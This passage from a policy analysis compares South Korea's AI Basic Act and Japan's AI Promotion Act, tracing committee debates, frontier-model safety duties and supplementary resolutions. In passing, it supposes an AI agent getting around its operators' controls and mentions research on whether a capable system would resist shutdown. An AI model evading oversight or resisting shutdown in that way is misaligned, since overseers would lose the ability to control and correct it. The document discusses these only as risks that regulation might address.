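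The requirement that some foreign companies appoint a domestic representative matters for frontier AI because most of the leading developers were foreign. Andrews reports in *South Korea's AI Basic Act* that Kyoungsic Min, a lawyer at the compliance firm VeraSafe, considers this requirement a unique feature of the law. The representative answers for the company's safety reports, which gives the ministry someone within its jurisdiction to hold responsible. Members voted on the outline of a safety regime and left its coverage to a government decree, which would set the user or revenue thresholds for foreign companies, the compute threshold, any additional high-impact fields and the extent of the defence exemption.

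### Martial law

On the night of 3 December President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and withdrew it within hours, after the Assembly voted against it. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December.

On 11 December the AI bill was between committees, and The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Must Be Passed Quickly for Korea* (2024) described it as stalled and its passage that year as uncertain. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, told reporters that morning that the procedures were almost complete and that the country needed the law soon. He was attending a science forum where Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had argued for an open-source AI platform. Yoo's own remarks were about computing infrastructure and giving private companies room to act. The article does not mention safety as a reason to pass the law quickly.

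Also on 11 December, Choonsik Yoo's MLex commentary *South Korea's AI ambitions become early victim of political deadlock* (2024) called the crisis a self-inflicted setback. Yoo wrote that the parties were turning to a likely presidential election while the country lost time in a race in which time mattered most.

### The Legislation and Judiciary Committee, 17 December

Three days after the impeachment, the Legislation and Judiciary Committee took up and approved the bill in a morning session. Members agreed that the law should pass promptly but disagreed about several of its provisions. The Asia Business Daily's *AI Basic Act Passes Judiciary Committee* gives the fullest account of the debate.

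Kim Yong-min of the Democratic Party, the main opposition party, questioned Article 4, which exempts AI for defence or national security and lets a presidential decree define which AI that covers. Kim said that leaving the definition to a decree amounted to excluding everything. Kim also said that someone had tracked lawmakers' locations during the "insurrection", as Kim called it, two weeks earlier, and asked whether AI could not be used in the same way. Kim asked whether the ministry had considered any safeguard for such a case, and suggested putting defence AI under the rules for high-impact AI. The four groups had made a similar request in October.

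Minister Yoo replied that a basic law should stay a basic law, and that defence could have its own law if it needed one. When Kim pressed the point, Yoo again said that matters requiring separate laws would be handled in later bills.

This was a fair description of how basic acts work but a weaker answer to Kim, because the exemption would take effect with the Act, while the law that was supposed to fill the gap was only a possibility. Kim's example was not ideal either. Criminal law and privacy law govern the tracking of members of parliament during a coup attempt, and an exemption from the AI Basic Act would not make it legal. The exemption matters more for the risk of an AI failure that kills many people, a risk nobody is reported to have mentioned. Military use is one of the more obvious ways this could happen, yet a model built for the armed forces can fall outside Article 32 however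 much compute went into it. A model that a company also sells to civilians would presumably remain covered.

Park Jun-tae of the ruling party objected next to Article 40, which lets the science ministry investigate when it finds or suspects a violation or receives a complaint. Park said that none of the original bills had contained this power, and that a committee should not add provisions to a merged bill that were not in the originals.

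Park's objection to the procedure was reasonable, because Article 40 first appeared in the merged bill and neither the experts at the September hearing nor the four groups had been able to comment on it. But the committee kept the article. By Shin & Kim's account, it lets the ministry investigate breaches of the Article 32 safety duty on the largest models as well as the duties on high-impact AI, and the fine for disobeying an order applies only to orders issued under Article 40. Without that article, the Article 32 duty would have had no sanction.

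The third dispute was between two ministries. Jeong Hyang-mi, who headed the copyright bureau at the Ministry of Culture, Sports and Tourism, asked for a new paragraph in the transparency article that would have made companies disclose only a list of the data used to train generative AI. Kim Hyun of the Democratic Party called this unacceptable and argued that a copyright provision did not belong in the Act because the Act already gave way to other laws with special rules. Minister Yoo said that Han Duck-soo, the prime minister and by then acting president, had settled the question that morning, and suggested that Jeong had gone outside the proper chain of command.

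Jeong was concerned about authors and artists, but a list of training data would also have given outsiders some information about what a general-purpose model was trained on. The four groups had wanted developers of such models to publish a summary for similar reasons. The surviving requirement is narrower and applies to providers of high-impact AI, who must include an outline of the training data in their plan for explaining the system's results. A company selling a program that ranks job applicants therefore has to say more about its data than the developer of a large chatbot that is not used in any listed field.

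### The vote, and the silence about compute

The plenary passed the bill on the afternoon of 26 December. Of the 264 members present, 260 voted in favour, one voted against and three abstained, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Passage of AI Basic Act and Abolition of Dantong Act*. On the same day the Assembly repealed the phone subsidy law and reclassified AI textbooks as ordinary teaching materials, so schools did not have to adopt them.

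The newspaper's accounts of the Judiciary Committee and the plenary do not mention the compute-based duty. The Judiciary Committee article describes the bill's safety provisions as provisions on high-impact AI and omits Article 32. As with the September hearing, only the official minutes could show whether a member raised the subject.

However, other descriptions of the law from those weeks are similar. In its press release on the vote, the Ministry of Science and ICT (2024) said the law regulates high-impact AI and generative AI. It mentioned Article 32 only by number and as a duty to ensure safety, without saying that the duty depended on scale. Shin & Kim also named these two categories as the law's targets and described the duty on large-scale AI further down. Soon after the Act became law, Choi Kyung-jin, the law professor who had testified in September, wrote in *Analyzing South Korea's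 Framework Act on the Development of AI* (2025) that regulation "primarily targets high-impact and generative AI". Min, who followed the bill for VeraSafe, recalled that most of the debate in the new Assembly had been about which government body would enforce the law and how far regulation should go.

The duty on frontier models probably passed almost unnoticed. Members were not necessarily careless, because the bill gave no figure for the threshold, which made it hard to debate. Companies may have held back for the same reason, preferring to wait for the decree. The vote of 260 to 1 is therefore very weak evidence of what the Assembly thought about catastrophic risk.

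The Assembly sent the bill to the government on 10 January 2025. Choi Sang-mok, who was by then acting president, had 15 days to veto it. Min told Andrews that a veto was very unlikely because every party supported the law. Investigators arrested Yoon on 15 January. On 21 January the government promulgated the bill, which the Korea Legislation Research Institute lists as Act No. 20676, with a year for preparation before it took effect.

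### Whether the crisis rushed the law

South Korea's parliament passed its first general AI law twelve days after impeaching the president, but the dates mostly suggest that it did not act in haste. The parties had reached their agreement three weeks before martial law, and the committee had voted unanimously for the bill a week before it. In November the press already expected the law to pass by the end of the year, as it did. At the height of the crisis, the minister and the press were worried about delay.

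There is also no sign that the crisis changed the text on frontier AI. The bans and the reporting duty for foundation models had already disappeared in November. The Judiciary Committee could have sent the bill back or altered it, but the changes that members and officials requested on 17 December concerned defence, investigations and copyright.

The crisis may have made legislators less willing to reopen the deal. According to an account published by APC, an international network of groups working on internet rights, the Act passed without partisan disagreement under the slogan "cooperation for people's livelihood", and only civil society organisations were critical. The parties were fighting over the presidency and had reason to show that they could still pass ordinary laws together. An AI bill that all of them supported suited that purpose, and a member with doubts about one article would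 have found it awkward to hold it up.

If any stage was hurried, it was the one in November. The subcommittee approved a text eight days after the party agreement, and the full committee approved it five days later. The merged text was much newer than the discussions behind the law, which the ministry's press release says lasted more than four years. People outside the Assembly had exactly one month between the full committee's approval and the final vote to contest the text, including its compute test, and martial law and the impeachment took up most of that month.

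## Japan, February 2024 to February 2025: from a proposed law on frontier developers to a promotion bill

In February 2024, before anyone had filed the bills that became the Korean Act, five experts working with Japan's ruling party proposed a law on frontier AI developers. It provided for safety tests, regular reports to the state, inspections and penalties. A year later the government was preparing a bill with none of these. The change happened inside the party and the government, before a bill reached the Diet.

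### The draft of February 2024

The Liberal Democratic Party had set up a project team on AI in January 2023, led by Masaaki Taira, a member of the lower house. Naoto Ikegai, a professor at Hitotsubashi University, and four lawyers, including Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, wrote the draft as volunteers from the team's working group. They called the proposed law the Basic Act for Promoting Responsible AI (責任あるAI推進基本法). The law existed only as an outline, in the nineteen slides of Tonomura, Okada and colleagues' *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024). The outline was a private proposal to the project team rather than a party bill, according to Atsumi & Sakai Policy Research Institute's *Publishing of a working draft* (2024).

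The European Union, the United States and China were all moving from guidelines to binding rules, and the group argued mainly that Japan would lack information about frontier models if it alone did not. It described two scenarios. In one, a company from a country outside the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's voluntary scheme, offers a frontier model in Japan, and the government cannot assess the risk because it knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the other, a large American model causes trouble, and its developer deals first with the American and European authorities, which have legal powers over it, while the Japanese government learns less, and later. Both scenarios apply to a data leak as much as to a catastrophe, so a politician could accept the argument without having a view on catastrophic risk.

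The state would have designated certain companies as "developers of specified AI foundation models", based on the scale and purpose of their models. The proposal was not aimed at start-ups or small models. The group did not settle how to measure scale, but suggested the number of parameters and the training data as indicators. It also left open whether companies would have to notify the state first, and whether the law would cover only models used in services offered in Japan.

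A designated developer would have had seven duties:

- test the safety of AI in particularly high-risk areas, both internally and through outsiders;
- share information about risks with other companies and the government;
- invest in cybersecurity to protect unpublished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model);
- have third parties look for vulnerabilities and report them;
- tell users when they are dealing with generative AI;
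- publish what its AI can and cannot do;
- promote research on the risks that AI poses to society.

Tonomura and colleagues took these duties from the voluntary commitments that fifteen companies had made to the American government. They left out an eighth, on building AI to help with society's greatest challenges. The American wording on testing gives biological and cyber risks as examples, but the Japanese version refers only to "particularly high-risk areas". The slides do not mention loss of human control, and none of the duties would have made a developer hold back a model that failed its tests. But the list does include outside testing and the protection of model weights, neither of which Korea's Article 32 mentions.

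The statute would have stated the duties in general terms, and companies or industry associations would have written the detailed standards. Japan already regulated large online platforms in a similar way. Developers would have reported regularly to the government, or to a third party such as the new AI safety institute, on their compliance. The government would have published its assessment and could have asked for corrections. If a developer neglected its duties or an incident occurred, officials could have demanded further reports and inspected the developer's premises.

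The group proposed administrative fines and criminal penalties but left the amounts for later. One slide applies the penalties to breaches of the reporting duty and of government orders, while another applies them to breaches of "duties and orders". It is therefore unclear whether a developer could have been punished for poor safety testing itself, or only for hiding it or disobeying an order.

### The council, the study group and the hearings

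The project team published its own white paper, *AIホワイトペーパー 2024 ステージⅡにおける新戦略*, on 11 April 2024. Its slogan was to make Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world. It recommended relying mainly on voluntary action, with guidelines and the "minimum necessary" binding law. That description could fit either a law covering only a handful of frontier developers or a law that placed no duties on them.

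The work then moved to the government. According to its minutes (2024), the AI Strategy Council, a panel of eight outside experts, received a paper on approaches to AI regulation on 22 May, the second day of the Seoul summit. In July the government set up a study group under the council to consider whether Japan needed an AI law, and the two bodies held their first joint meeting (2024) on 2 August.

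Yutaka Matsuo, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired both. The study group had fourteen members. By their listed positions, five came from companies or industry associations, five from universities and two from law firms. The others were a consumer advocate and Akiko Murakami, the head of the safety institute. Of the five people behind the February draft, Ikegai and Tonomura sat in the study group and Okada sat on the council.

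The study group heard fifteen outside witnesses in three sessions in August and September. They included a law professor, a practising lawyer, the city of Kobe, a bank, a parcel delivery company and the Japanese AI developer Preferred Networks.

Three large American developers attended the last session, on 12 September: Microsoft, Meta and Google (2024), which sent Asia-Pacific policy staff. The list of witnesses does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or any organisation that works mainly on catastrophic risk.

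On 26 December, the day the Korean Assembly passed its Act, the study group discussed a draft report for an hour. A half-hour joint meeting at the prime minister's office then approved it for public comment. Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba told ministers to prepare a bill for early submission to the Diet. The minutes, *AI戦略会議（第12回）・AI制度研究会（第6回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2024), also record Matsuo's summary of the plan for "large-scale general-purpose AI" and other systems, under which the state would write guidelines based on the Hiroshima principles and encourage companies to follow them. It would investigate malicious cases and keep track of what the main developers were doing.

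### Which dangers the interim report named

The two bodies adopted the final version, *中間とりまとめ* (2025), on 4 February 2025. It covers both the misuse of AI to make weapons and loss of control. The introduction mentions that AI could be used to develop chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and carry out cyberattacks. A later passage leaves these risks to the ministries responsible for national security, which were to consider what further measures they needed. Another passage warns that many linked AI systems might one day support basic services and cause widespread disruption if they behaved unexpectedly.

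A table lists fourteen risks and the existing laws that deal with each one. For deepfakes, it lists the criminal code and several other statutes. It gives "none" as the existing law for the risk that people lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) and society falls into disorder.

The December version also listed "none" as the law covering harmful relationships between people and chatbots. Officials added the Basic Act on Suicide Prevention after a member of the public suggested it, which left loss of control as the only risk in the table without a law. The report proposes no law for it. Its general rule is that the government should consider changing the rules once new risks have materialised and existing frameworks can't handle them. This has the same weakness as the Korean principle of "permit first, regulate later".

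One industry body, the electronics association JEITA, supported relying on existing laws but wrote that any new law should concentrate on risks that no existing law covered, such as loss of control of AGI. The government's summary of the consultation (2025) shows officials replying that they would treat this as a reference for future policy, the same reply they gave to most comments.

The report also raises doubts about compute thresholds. It describes the European and American thresholds, notes that developers had begun to build capable models that did not depend on scale, and concludes that the choice of criteria needed more study. Google agreed that risk does not depend on a model's size. Salesforce thought compute was an important factor but should not be the only one, while JEITA wanted Japan to consider criteria, including compute, in step with other countries. These doubts are a good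 reason not to rely on compute alone, but a weaker reason to have no special rules for frontier developers, since the February draft had left the choice of indicator open.

### Why voluntary action, and where a law

The interim report compares rules backed by penalties with voluntary guidelines. Penalties make rules more effective, but they can hold back a new field, and the state needs time to define exactly what it is forbidding. Guidelines can change quickly, but they depend on companies' willingness to follow them. The council and study group added that Japanese companies take compliance so seriously that a new regulation might make them more hesitant than necessary about research and new services. They concluded that binding rules should cover only problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily.

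JEITA objected that foreign companies supplied much of the generative AI used in Japan, so the habits of Japanese companies were the wrong starting point. The report acknowledges the foreign share and says any system should cover foreign companies too. The objection is particularly strong for frontier models, because Japanese companies' tendency towards caution is weak evidence of how an American or Chinese developer would respond to a guideline.

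The report recommends legislation in three areas:

- **Coordination:** a government headquarters for AI, with a national strategy and the authority to ask ministries for cooperation.
- **Information:** a legal basis for asking Japanese and foreign companies to cooperate when the government studies how they develop and use AI.
- **Serious incidents:** government investigations when AI violates people's rights or is likely to, followed by guidance, advice and information for the public.

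The second and third address the concern behind the February draft, that the Japanese government would be left uninformed, but they lack the draft's powers of compulsion. The report argues that even a duty without penalties influences companies once it is written into law. That is plausible for a company with a Japanese office and government customers, but less so for a developer with no presence in Japan, although the draft's inspections and fines would have been hard to enforce against such a developer too. The plan is also circular, because the government would regulate where voluntary action failed but would depend largely on companies' cooperation to find out whether it had failed.

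### The draft and the bill compared

Officials were already writing the bill during this discussion. A Cabinet Office outline prepared for the Cabinet Legislation Bureau in December 2024 has the structure of a promotion law. It contains principles on research capacity and international competitiveness, and provides for a national plan and a strategy headquarters. By January the Cabinet Office had an article-by-article explanation (2025) ready for the bureau.

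The table compares the February 2024 draft with the bill that the government went on to submit.

| Point | Draft of February 2024 | Government bill of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of foundation models of a certain scale and purpose | All businesses that develop, provide or use AI |
| Designation | By the state; criteria left open | None |
| Safety testing | Internal and external tests in high-risk areas | No duty; the state writes guidelines |
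| Protection of model weights | Duty to invest in cybersecurity | No specific duty |
| Reporting | Regular reports on compliance | No regular reports; a general duty to cooperate with government measures |
| Sharing risk information | Duty to share with companies and government | No specific duty; the state collects information |
| Investigation | Demands for reports and on-site inspections | Studies of harmful cases, without powers of inspection |
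| Response to failings | Requests for correction, published assessments | Guidance, advice and information |
| Penalties | Administrative fines and criminal penalties | None |

The bill covers far more companies but requires much less of each. Hogan Lovells' *APAC AI Monitor* (2025) explains that the bill's broad category of business includes companies that merely intend to use AI in their work. A duty to run expensive safety tests would make no sense for most of them. After officials dropped the separate category for frontier developers, the bill had no obvious place for such a duty.

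The two texts also have much in common. The draft included subsidies, training for AI specialists and a stronger safety institute, and the bill kept the emphasis on research and skills. The Cabinet Office's outline of the bill (2025) justifies it partly by Japan's lag in private AI investment, which was about 0.7 billion dollars in 2023, against 67 billion in the United States. The government also used public demand for regulation to argue for the bill, though the bill imposed very little. The same page cites a survey in which only 13% of Japanese respondents thought existing rules made AI safe to use, and 77% wanted regulation.

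### Who argued against binding duties

The minutes of the December and February meetings do not mention the February 2024 draft, so they do not show that anyone rejected it, but they do record arguments against its main features. At the study group's meeting on 26 December, one member, whom the study group's minutes (2024) do not name, said that starting with penalties would tie people up in the details of each duty. The member preferred a flexible law for now and thought the government could consider a next stage once it had some experience. Another member wanted any duties to be clear and limited to what was necessary.

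At the joint meeting later that morning, a member who spoke up for business praised the draft report for its consideration for companies. The member wanted to start from existing laws and guidelines, identify the remaining risks in each industry, and only then discuss binding rules. Another member, concerned about consumers, asked for strict regulation of AI-enabled fraud. In February another said that the state's duty to protect lives and rights can outweigh short-term innovation, according to *AI戦略会議（第13回）・AI制度研究会（第7回）合同会議 議事要旨* (2025). But the members approved the report without objection at both joint meetings, which Ikegai, Tonomura and Okada all attended.

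Companies made the case more openly in the public consultation, which ran from 27 December to 23 January. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business group, argued that penalties could discourage research and that duties without penalties would be effective enough. Amazon opposed broad demands for training data. Microsoft wanted companies to report only confirmed accidents, not potential accidents or near misses. That would reduce the burden on companies, but near misses may be the most useful evidence of catastrophic risk a government can get before a disaster.

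Individuals sent 4,217 of the 4,557 comments, and many wanted penalties. Their main concerns were copyright, deepfakes and false information. As in South Korea, much of the public pressure for binding rules was about harms other than catastrophic risk.

The consultation probably had little influence on the basic decision. The draft report already favoured voluntary action when the consultation opened, and officials told the February meeting that their revisions had not changed the substance. The comments show what companies wanted, but they are weaker evidence of why the government agreed. Google, Microsoft and Meta had spoken to the study group in September, early enough to affect the decision, but saying that they persuaded the group would be a guess.

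Events abroad may also have weakened the case for the February draft. Habuka (2025) recalls in *Japan Shifting AI Strategy* that in early 2024 major new AI regulation seemed imminent in the leading developed economies. The draft's warning that Japan might be left alone without binding rules relied on that expectation. Donald Trump's election in November made a change in American policy likely, and on 20 January 2025 he revoked the executive order that the draft had cited. The records of the two December meetings show no speaker giving these events as a reason, so their influence is also an inference.

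At a meeting on 4 February 2025, a member said that the past week's events were a good example of why the government needed to keep itself informed about AI companies. The minutes do not specify the events, but the member may have meant the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose R1 model had caused a fall in American technology shares on 27 January. The first scenario on the working group's slides had been a capable model from a country outside the Hiroshima process. Taira, who had led the party's project team and was now digital minister, told the meeting that Japan would still aim to be the world's most AI-friendly country. Minoru Kiuchi, the minister responsible for the bill, closed the meeting by promising to try to submit it during the current Diet session.

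## Japan, February to June 2025: what the Diet asked about advanced AI

Minoru Kiuchi kept to the timetable, and the cabinet adopted the AI bill and sent it to the Diet on 28 February 2025, according to *AI新法を読み解く* (2025), the law firm Nishimura & Asahi's guide to what would become Japan's first comprehensive law on AI. The bill left out the duties on frontier developers that experts had drafted for the ruling party a year earlier. Members of the Diet did not amend the bill to restore them. Instead, the Cabinet Committees of both houses asked the government to consider stricter rules in certain circumstances, but neither asked for safety tests of advanced models.

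The government justified the bill by citing Japan's low investment in AI and two comparisons with other countries, both in the Cabinet Office's outline. In the first, only 9% of people in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 56% in China and 46% in the United States, and 47% of Japanese companies used it at work, compared with about 85% in those two countries. In the second, Japanese respondents were more likely than Americans, Germans or Chinese to want AI regulated, and much less likely to think that existing rules made it safe.

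Together, the figures suggest that one reason to deal with AI's risks is to promote its use, since people who feel safe with AI will use it more. That reasoning applies to leaks, fraud and fake images, which put ordinary users off. But it gives a government little reason to worry about a model's hidden ability to help someone build a weapon, because hardly anyone stops using a chatbot over that.

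### The articles that bear on safety

The Act has a single definition of AI and no separate category for powerful models. In the official translation by Japanese Law Translation, Article 2 covers technology that substitutes for human cognition, inference and judgement, along with systems that process an input and produce an output. Both a spam filter and a frontier model meet this definition, and no later article depends on a model's size or abilities. Article 12 comes closest to addressing scale. It says the state should help researchers and businesses share facilities for large-scale information processing, which would make computation more widely available, whereas Korea imposes a safety duty when a large amount of computation is used.

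Article 3 sets out the basic principles. Its second paragraph cites AI's importance to national security as a reason for Japan to keep the ability to develop it at home. The safety principle is in the fourth paragraph, which deals with AI that people develop or use "for wrong purposes or in inappropriate methods". It calls for transparency and other necessary measures in both development and use. The Japanese text, printed beside the English on Japanese Law Translation, does not specify who must take these measures, but its word for them (施策) normally means government policy, so the duty falls on the state and not directly on developers.

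Some catastrophic risks fit this principle better than others. An attack with a biological weapon is a crime, and the paragraph covers the use of AI for crime. Loss of control is harder to fit, because a developer could lose control of a model while pursuing a proper purpose with the same methods as the rest of the industry. A government could argue that training a very capable model without adequate tests is an "inappropriate method", but it would have to make that case itself because the Act does not define the phrase.

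Under Article 13, the state writes guidelines that follow the purport of international norms. The word "purport" gives officials some latitude, since they can keep to the general aim of a text such as the Hiroshima code without copying each of its commitments. The guidelines could include testing for dangerous abilities and protection of model weights, or leave both out. The article sets no deadline and no minimum content.

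Article 16 gives the state three kinds of study to carry out:

- collecting information on how AI research and use are developing in Japan and abroad;
- analysing cases in which the wrongful or inappropriate development or use of AI has infringed people's rights and interests, and considering what to do about them;
- other research that helps to promote AI.

Based on the results, the state gives guidance, advice and information to research institutes, businesses and others, or takes other necessary measures. "Others" is broad enough to include the public, so officials could use the article to warn people about a product.

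The second kind of study is narrower than the interim report's proposal, which also covered likely violations. The Japanese text of Article 16 refers to cases where an infringement has occurred (侵害が生じた事案). Neither a laboratory test showing that a model can help design a pathogen nor an incident in which an AI agent gets around its operators' controls but does no damage is such a case. Officials could still look into either one as part of following trends in AI research, or as "other research", so the government can study frontier models under the article before anything goes wrong.

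Under Article 7, businesses that develop, provide or use AI "must cooperate" with the state's measures. Universities and other research institutes only have to endeavour to cooperate under Article 6, as do citizens under Article 8. A company that sells access to a frontier model clearly falls under Article 7. An institute that trains a powerful model purely for research probably falls under Article 6, although its model may pose the same risk.

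Article 7 puts promotion first for businesses too. They are to endeavour to use AI actively, make their work more efficient and create new industries, and their duty to cooperate comes after that. One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026) concludes that Article 7 is in substance the only one of the 28 articles addressed to companies.

### If a company refuses

If a foreign developer's chatbot helped a user in Japan plan a poisoning, officials who wanted to know how the developer had tested the model could open a study under Article 16 and ask for the test results. The developer would have a legal duty to cooperate under Article 7, but if it declined, the Act gives officials no way to enter its offices, order it to produce documents, fine it or take its service off the market. They could still advise the developer to change its practices, advise other companies, and tell the public what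 they know.

Advice of this kind counts as administrative guidance under Japan's Administrative Procedure Act, so compliance is voluntary and officials may not treat a company unfavourably for ignoring it. Officials can probably publish facts so that users can protect themselves, but it is more doubtful that they could publish a company's name to punish it. It is also unclear how this rule fits with the duty to cooperate in Article 7. If a guideline or a piece of advice counts as a government measure, a company that ignores it has arguably broken that duty, but without a sanction the question may never reach a court.

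The new cabinet headquarters has no stronger powers over companies. Article 25 lets it request materials, opinions and explanations from ministries, local governments and public corporations. It can ask anyone else, including a private developer, only when it finds this particularly necessary, and the Japanese text then uses a softer verb (依頼する), closer to asking a favour than to making a demand.

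The cabinet cannot fill the gap by decree either. In Japan a cabinet order can impose a duty only where a statute authorises it, and the Act's one general authorisation, Article 28, is limited to matters concerning the headquarters. In Korea, by contrast, the government sets the compute threshold by decree. To bind frontier developers, a Japanese government would need the Diet to pass a new law or an amendment.

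Unlike Korea's law, the Act also does not require larger foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. If a developer has no office in Japan, officials might have nobody in the country to ask.

Companies are still subject to other laws. The government presented the Act as an addition to the criminal code and industry-specific laws, which keep their own penalties. A person who uses AI to commit fraud or plan a killing can go to prison. But these laws mostly punish people who intentionally cause harm or prepare to do so. They do not ordinarily require the developer of a general-purpose model to test it for dangerous abilities, as a safety duty would.

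One Asia Lawyers warns its clients that they still need to act even though the law has no penalties, because government guidelines set the standard of conduct in practice. This is sensible advice for a Japanese company whose customers and business partners expect it to follow official guidance, but the guidelines offer less reassurance about a developer that has decided to withhold its test results for commercial reasons.

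### The bill in the two houses

The lower house considered the bill first and passed it on 24 April, 55 days after the cabinet submitted it. The supplementary resolution by the house's Cabinet Committee (2025) is dated the same day.

The upper house, where the governing coalition still had a majority, took up the bill in a plenary session on 16 May. Its Cabinet Committee adopted its own supplementary resolution (2025) on 27 May, and the house passed the bill the next day by a majority vote, according to The Japan News' *Japan's House of Councillors passes AI promotion bill* (2025). In reports of Diet votes, that phrase usually means that some members voted against. The Korean Assembly's vote of 260 to 1 was closer to unanimous, on a law that placed greater demands on developers.

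The bill contained no clause on frontier AI, so neither house's vote should be read as a decision about it. Members could support the bill without rejecting safety duties, or oppose it for reasons unrelated to powerful models. The Act has the same four chapters and 28 articles as the bill introduced in the Diet, which suggests that neither house made large changes.

The amount of drafting that a frontier duty would have needed explains this better than lack of time does. Members would have had to define the models it covered, choose a regulator, and write powers of inspection and penalties into a bill that was not designed for them. The experts' draft of 2024 could have been a starting point, but it had left the criteria for designating developers open. Members of the lower house had the full text for almost eight weeks before they voted, whereas the text of Korea's merged bill was not yet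 public on the day the full committee approved it.

The government needed votes from outside its coalition in the lower house, so an opposition party could have made its support conditional on a duty for the largest developers. The final text contains no such duty, which means either that no party whose support the government needed insisted on one, or that the parties that wanted one accepted a resolution instead. The second explanation is plausible because the resolutions address companies that refuse to cooperate.

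### Two resolutions, fifteen and twenty requests

The minister in charge customarily responds to a supplementary resolution by promising that the government will respect it, and members can later cite it if the government does nothing. The lower house committee made fifteen requests and the upper house committee made twenty. Much of the wording is identical, so the differences show what the upper house committee wanted to add.

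These texts record what each committee could agree on. Members' questions, ministers' answers and expert testimony are in the Diet's minutes instead, so a member could have questioned Kiuchi at length about loss of control without any resolution mentioning it.

Neither committee's resolution uses the terms for artificial general intelligence, uncontrollable AI (制御不能) or humanity (人類), and neither mentions weapons. Their agenda is narrower than that of the interim report, which included both weapons and loss of control among the risks of AI. The table lists the requests most relevant to safety.

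| Subject | Lower house committee, 24 April | Upper house committee, 27 May |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment | Promote research | Same |
| Safety evaluation of models | No request | No request |
| The AI safety institute | No request | No request |
| AI-made sexual images | Strict enforcement, protection of victims, more requests to remove images | Also an easier process for victims who file complaints, and preventive education |
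| Companies that ignore guidance | Consider effective measures where serious risk may arise | Consider effective measures, including for overseas companies |
| Early detection of accidents | No request | Build a system for sharing information and detecting accidents or possible accidents |
| Risks that existing rules cannot handle | Consider regulation in proportion to the risk, once the risk has emerged | Same |
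| Review of the law | Constant review | Same |

### Alignment without evaluation

The Diet came closest to addressing loss of control in the first item of both resolutions. After a sentence on human dignity, each committee asked the government to promote research from an AI alignment standpoint, defining alignment as making AI act in line with human ethics, values and purposes. Researchers who worry about losing control of advanced AI regard this as the central technical problem. Both committees put it first, although the rest of each list deals largely with skills, investment and the use of AI in government.

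The committees' request for alignment research fits easily within the Act, since Article 11 already directs the state to promote AI research from basic science to practical application. But the committees named no budget, institution or deadline. "Alignment" also covers both stopping a chatbot from insulting people and studying whether a very capable system would resist being switched off, so the government could satisfy the request with the first kind of work alone.

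Alignment research looks for ways to make models behave as intended, while safety evaluation tests whether a particular model does so and what it could do if misused. Japan had founded a public institute for safety evaluation in 2024, and the institute's head had sat on the study group behind the bill. Neither committee asked the government to strengthen the institute, give it access to unreleased models or have anyone test frontier systems.

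The upper house committee did use the word "safety" in a new item on technology that reduces the risks of AI. It asked for more research on such technology, for companies to be more transparent and prevent inappropriate outputs, and for government and business to work together on safety, for instance by publicising good practice. Its examples of risk were discrimination, prejudice and false information, which are faults in a system's output, and a company can correct many of them after release. Nothing in the item suggests that the committee was thinking of abilities that a developer should look for before release.

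### Sexual images and other present harms

Both committees were much more specific about deepfake pornography, especially images made from pictures of children. They asked the government to enforce existing laws strictly, protect victims and press website operators harder to remove illegal material. They also asked it to study how to make these measures more effective and act on the findings. The upper house committee added that filing a criminal complaint should be less of a burden for victims, and that education in schools and for the public was needed to prevent the abuse.

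The subject takes up only one item in each resolution, too little to crowd out frontier AI, but it is covered in unusual detail. The harm was already happening, there were offences to enforce, and members could tell what the police, website operators and teachers each had to do. For catastrophic risk, the committees would have had to imagine the harm and then decide who should prevent it. South Korea's legislators had faced the same contrast during the Telegram scandal of 2024.

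The upper house committee's other additions also focused on effects that people could already see. One concerned jobs and economic inequality. In another, the committee asked the government to consider data centres' demand for electricity, the heat they give off and the sunlight they block for their neighbours. After a month of further work in the second house, the list of requests still did not include tests of AI models.

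### Companies that do not listen

The lower house committee's ninth item addresses the weakness of Articles 7 and 16. In the first half, which favours business, the committee asks officials to protect trade secrets and avoid excessive burdens or demands for disclosure when they study or advise a company. In the second half, it asks the government to consider effective measures against companies that do not respond to guidance on matters where serious risk may arise, and to act on its conclusions.

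This is probably the most useful sentence in either resolution for frontier AI. It applies where serious risk *may* arise, so the government need not wait until someone is harmed. It also allows for the possibility that advice alone will fail. A later government that wanted powers to inspect frontier developers could cite it as a request from the Diet. Its two halves conflict, though, because the evidence officials would need about a dangerous model is likely to be what its developer considers a trade secret.

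The upper house committee separated the two halves and rewrote the second. It asked for effective measures to deal with overseas companies and companies that ignore guidance, and for closer international cooperation. That improves the request, since most frontier developers are foreign. But the new version no longer mentions serious risk, and it appears in an item about incidents that have infringed people's rights. It therefore deals better with companies abroad but is less forward-looking than the lower house version. The government received both versions, which together indicate that the Diet was concerned with both future risks and foreign companies.

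The same upper house item calls for companies, users and officials to share information in ordinary times, so that they can quickly detect an accident or the possibility of one. Article 16 does not spell this out. Such a system could collect reports of near misses, which Microsoft, in the public consultation, had asked the government to leave out of any reporting requirement. For catastrophic risk, it would be one of the more valuable things the state could build under this law. Its weakness is that developers would still supply the information voluntarily.

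Both committees also wanted developers that file reports under the Hiroshima scheme to be able to use them, as far as possible, to meet reporting duties under existing Japanese laws. This may encourage voluntary reporting by reducing duplicate work, but it puts no pressure on developers that file nothing.

Both committees also gave the foreign origin of most AI services, and the poor quality of foreign models' output in Japanese, as reasons to support Japanese models. Domestic developers would be easier for Japanese officials to question, but the committees cited language and competitiveness to justify the support and attached no safety conditions to it.

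### When stricter rules would come

In each resolution, the committees asked the government to keep up with the latest knowledge about AI's risks and to consider constantly what response was needed. They also asked it to consider regulatory measures, with strictness based on the degree of risk, if new risks emerged that existing laws and guidelines could not handle.

This request largely repeats the general rule in the interim report and has the same drawback, that regulation follows the risk. How serious the drawback is depends on what it means for a risk to "emerge". The Japanese term, 顕在化, describes something latent becoming apparent. On a strict reading, a risk becomes apparent when it first hurts someone, which is too late for a very large disaster. It could also become apparent in a test, on a looser reading, for instance when evaluators find that a model can guide a novice through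 producing a nerve agent. The looser reading would make the request a reasonable basis for rules on frontier models, but somebody would have to run the test and report the result to the government, and the committees had not asked for either.

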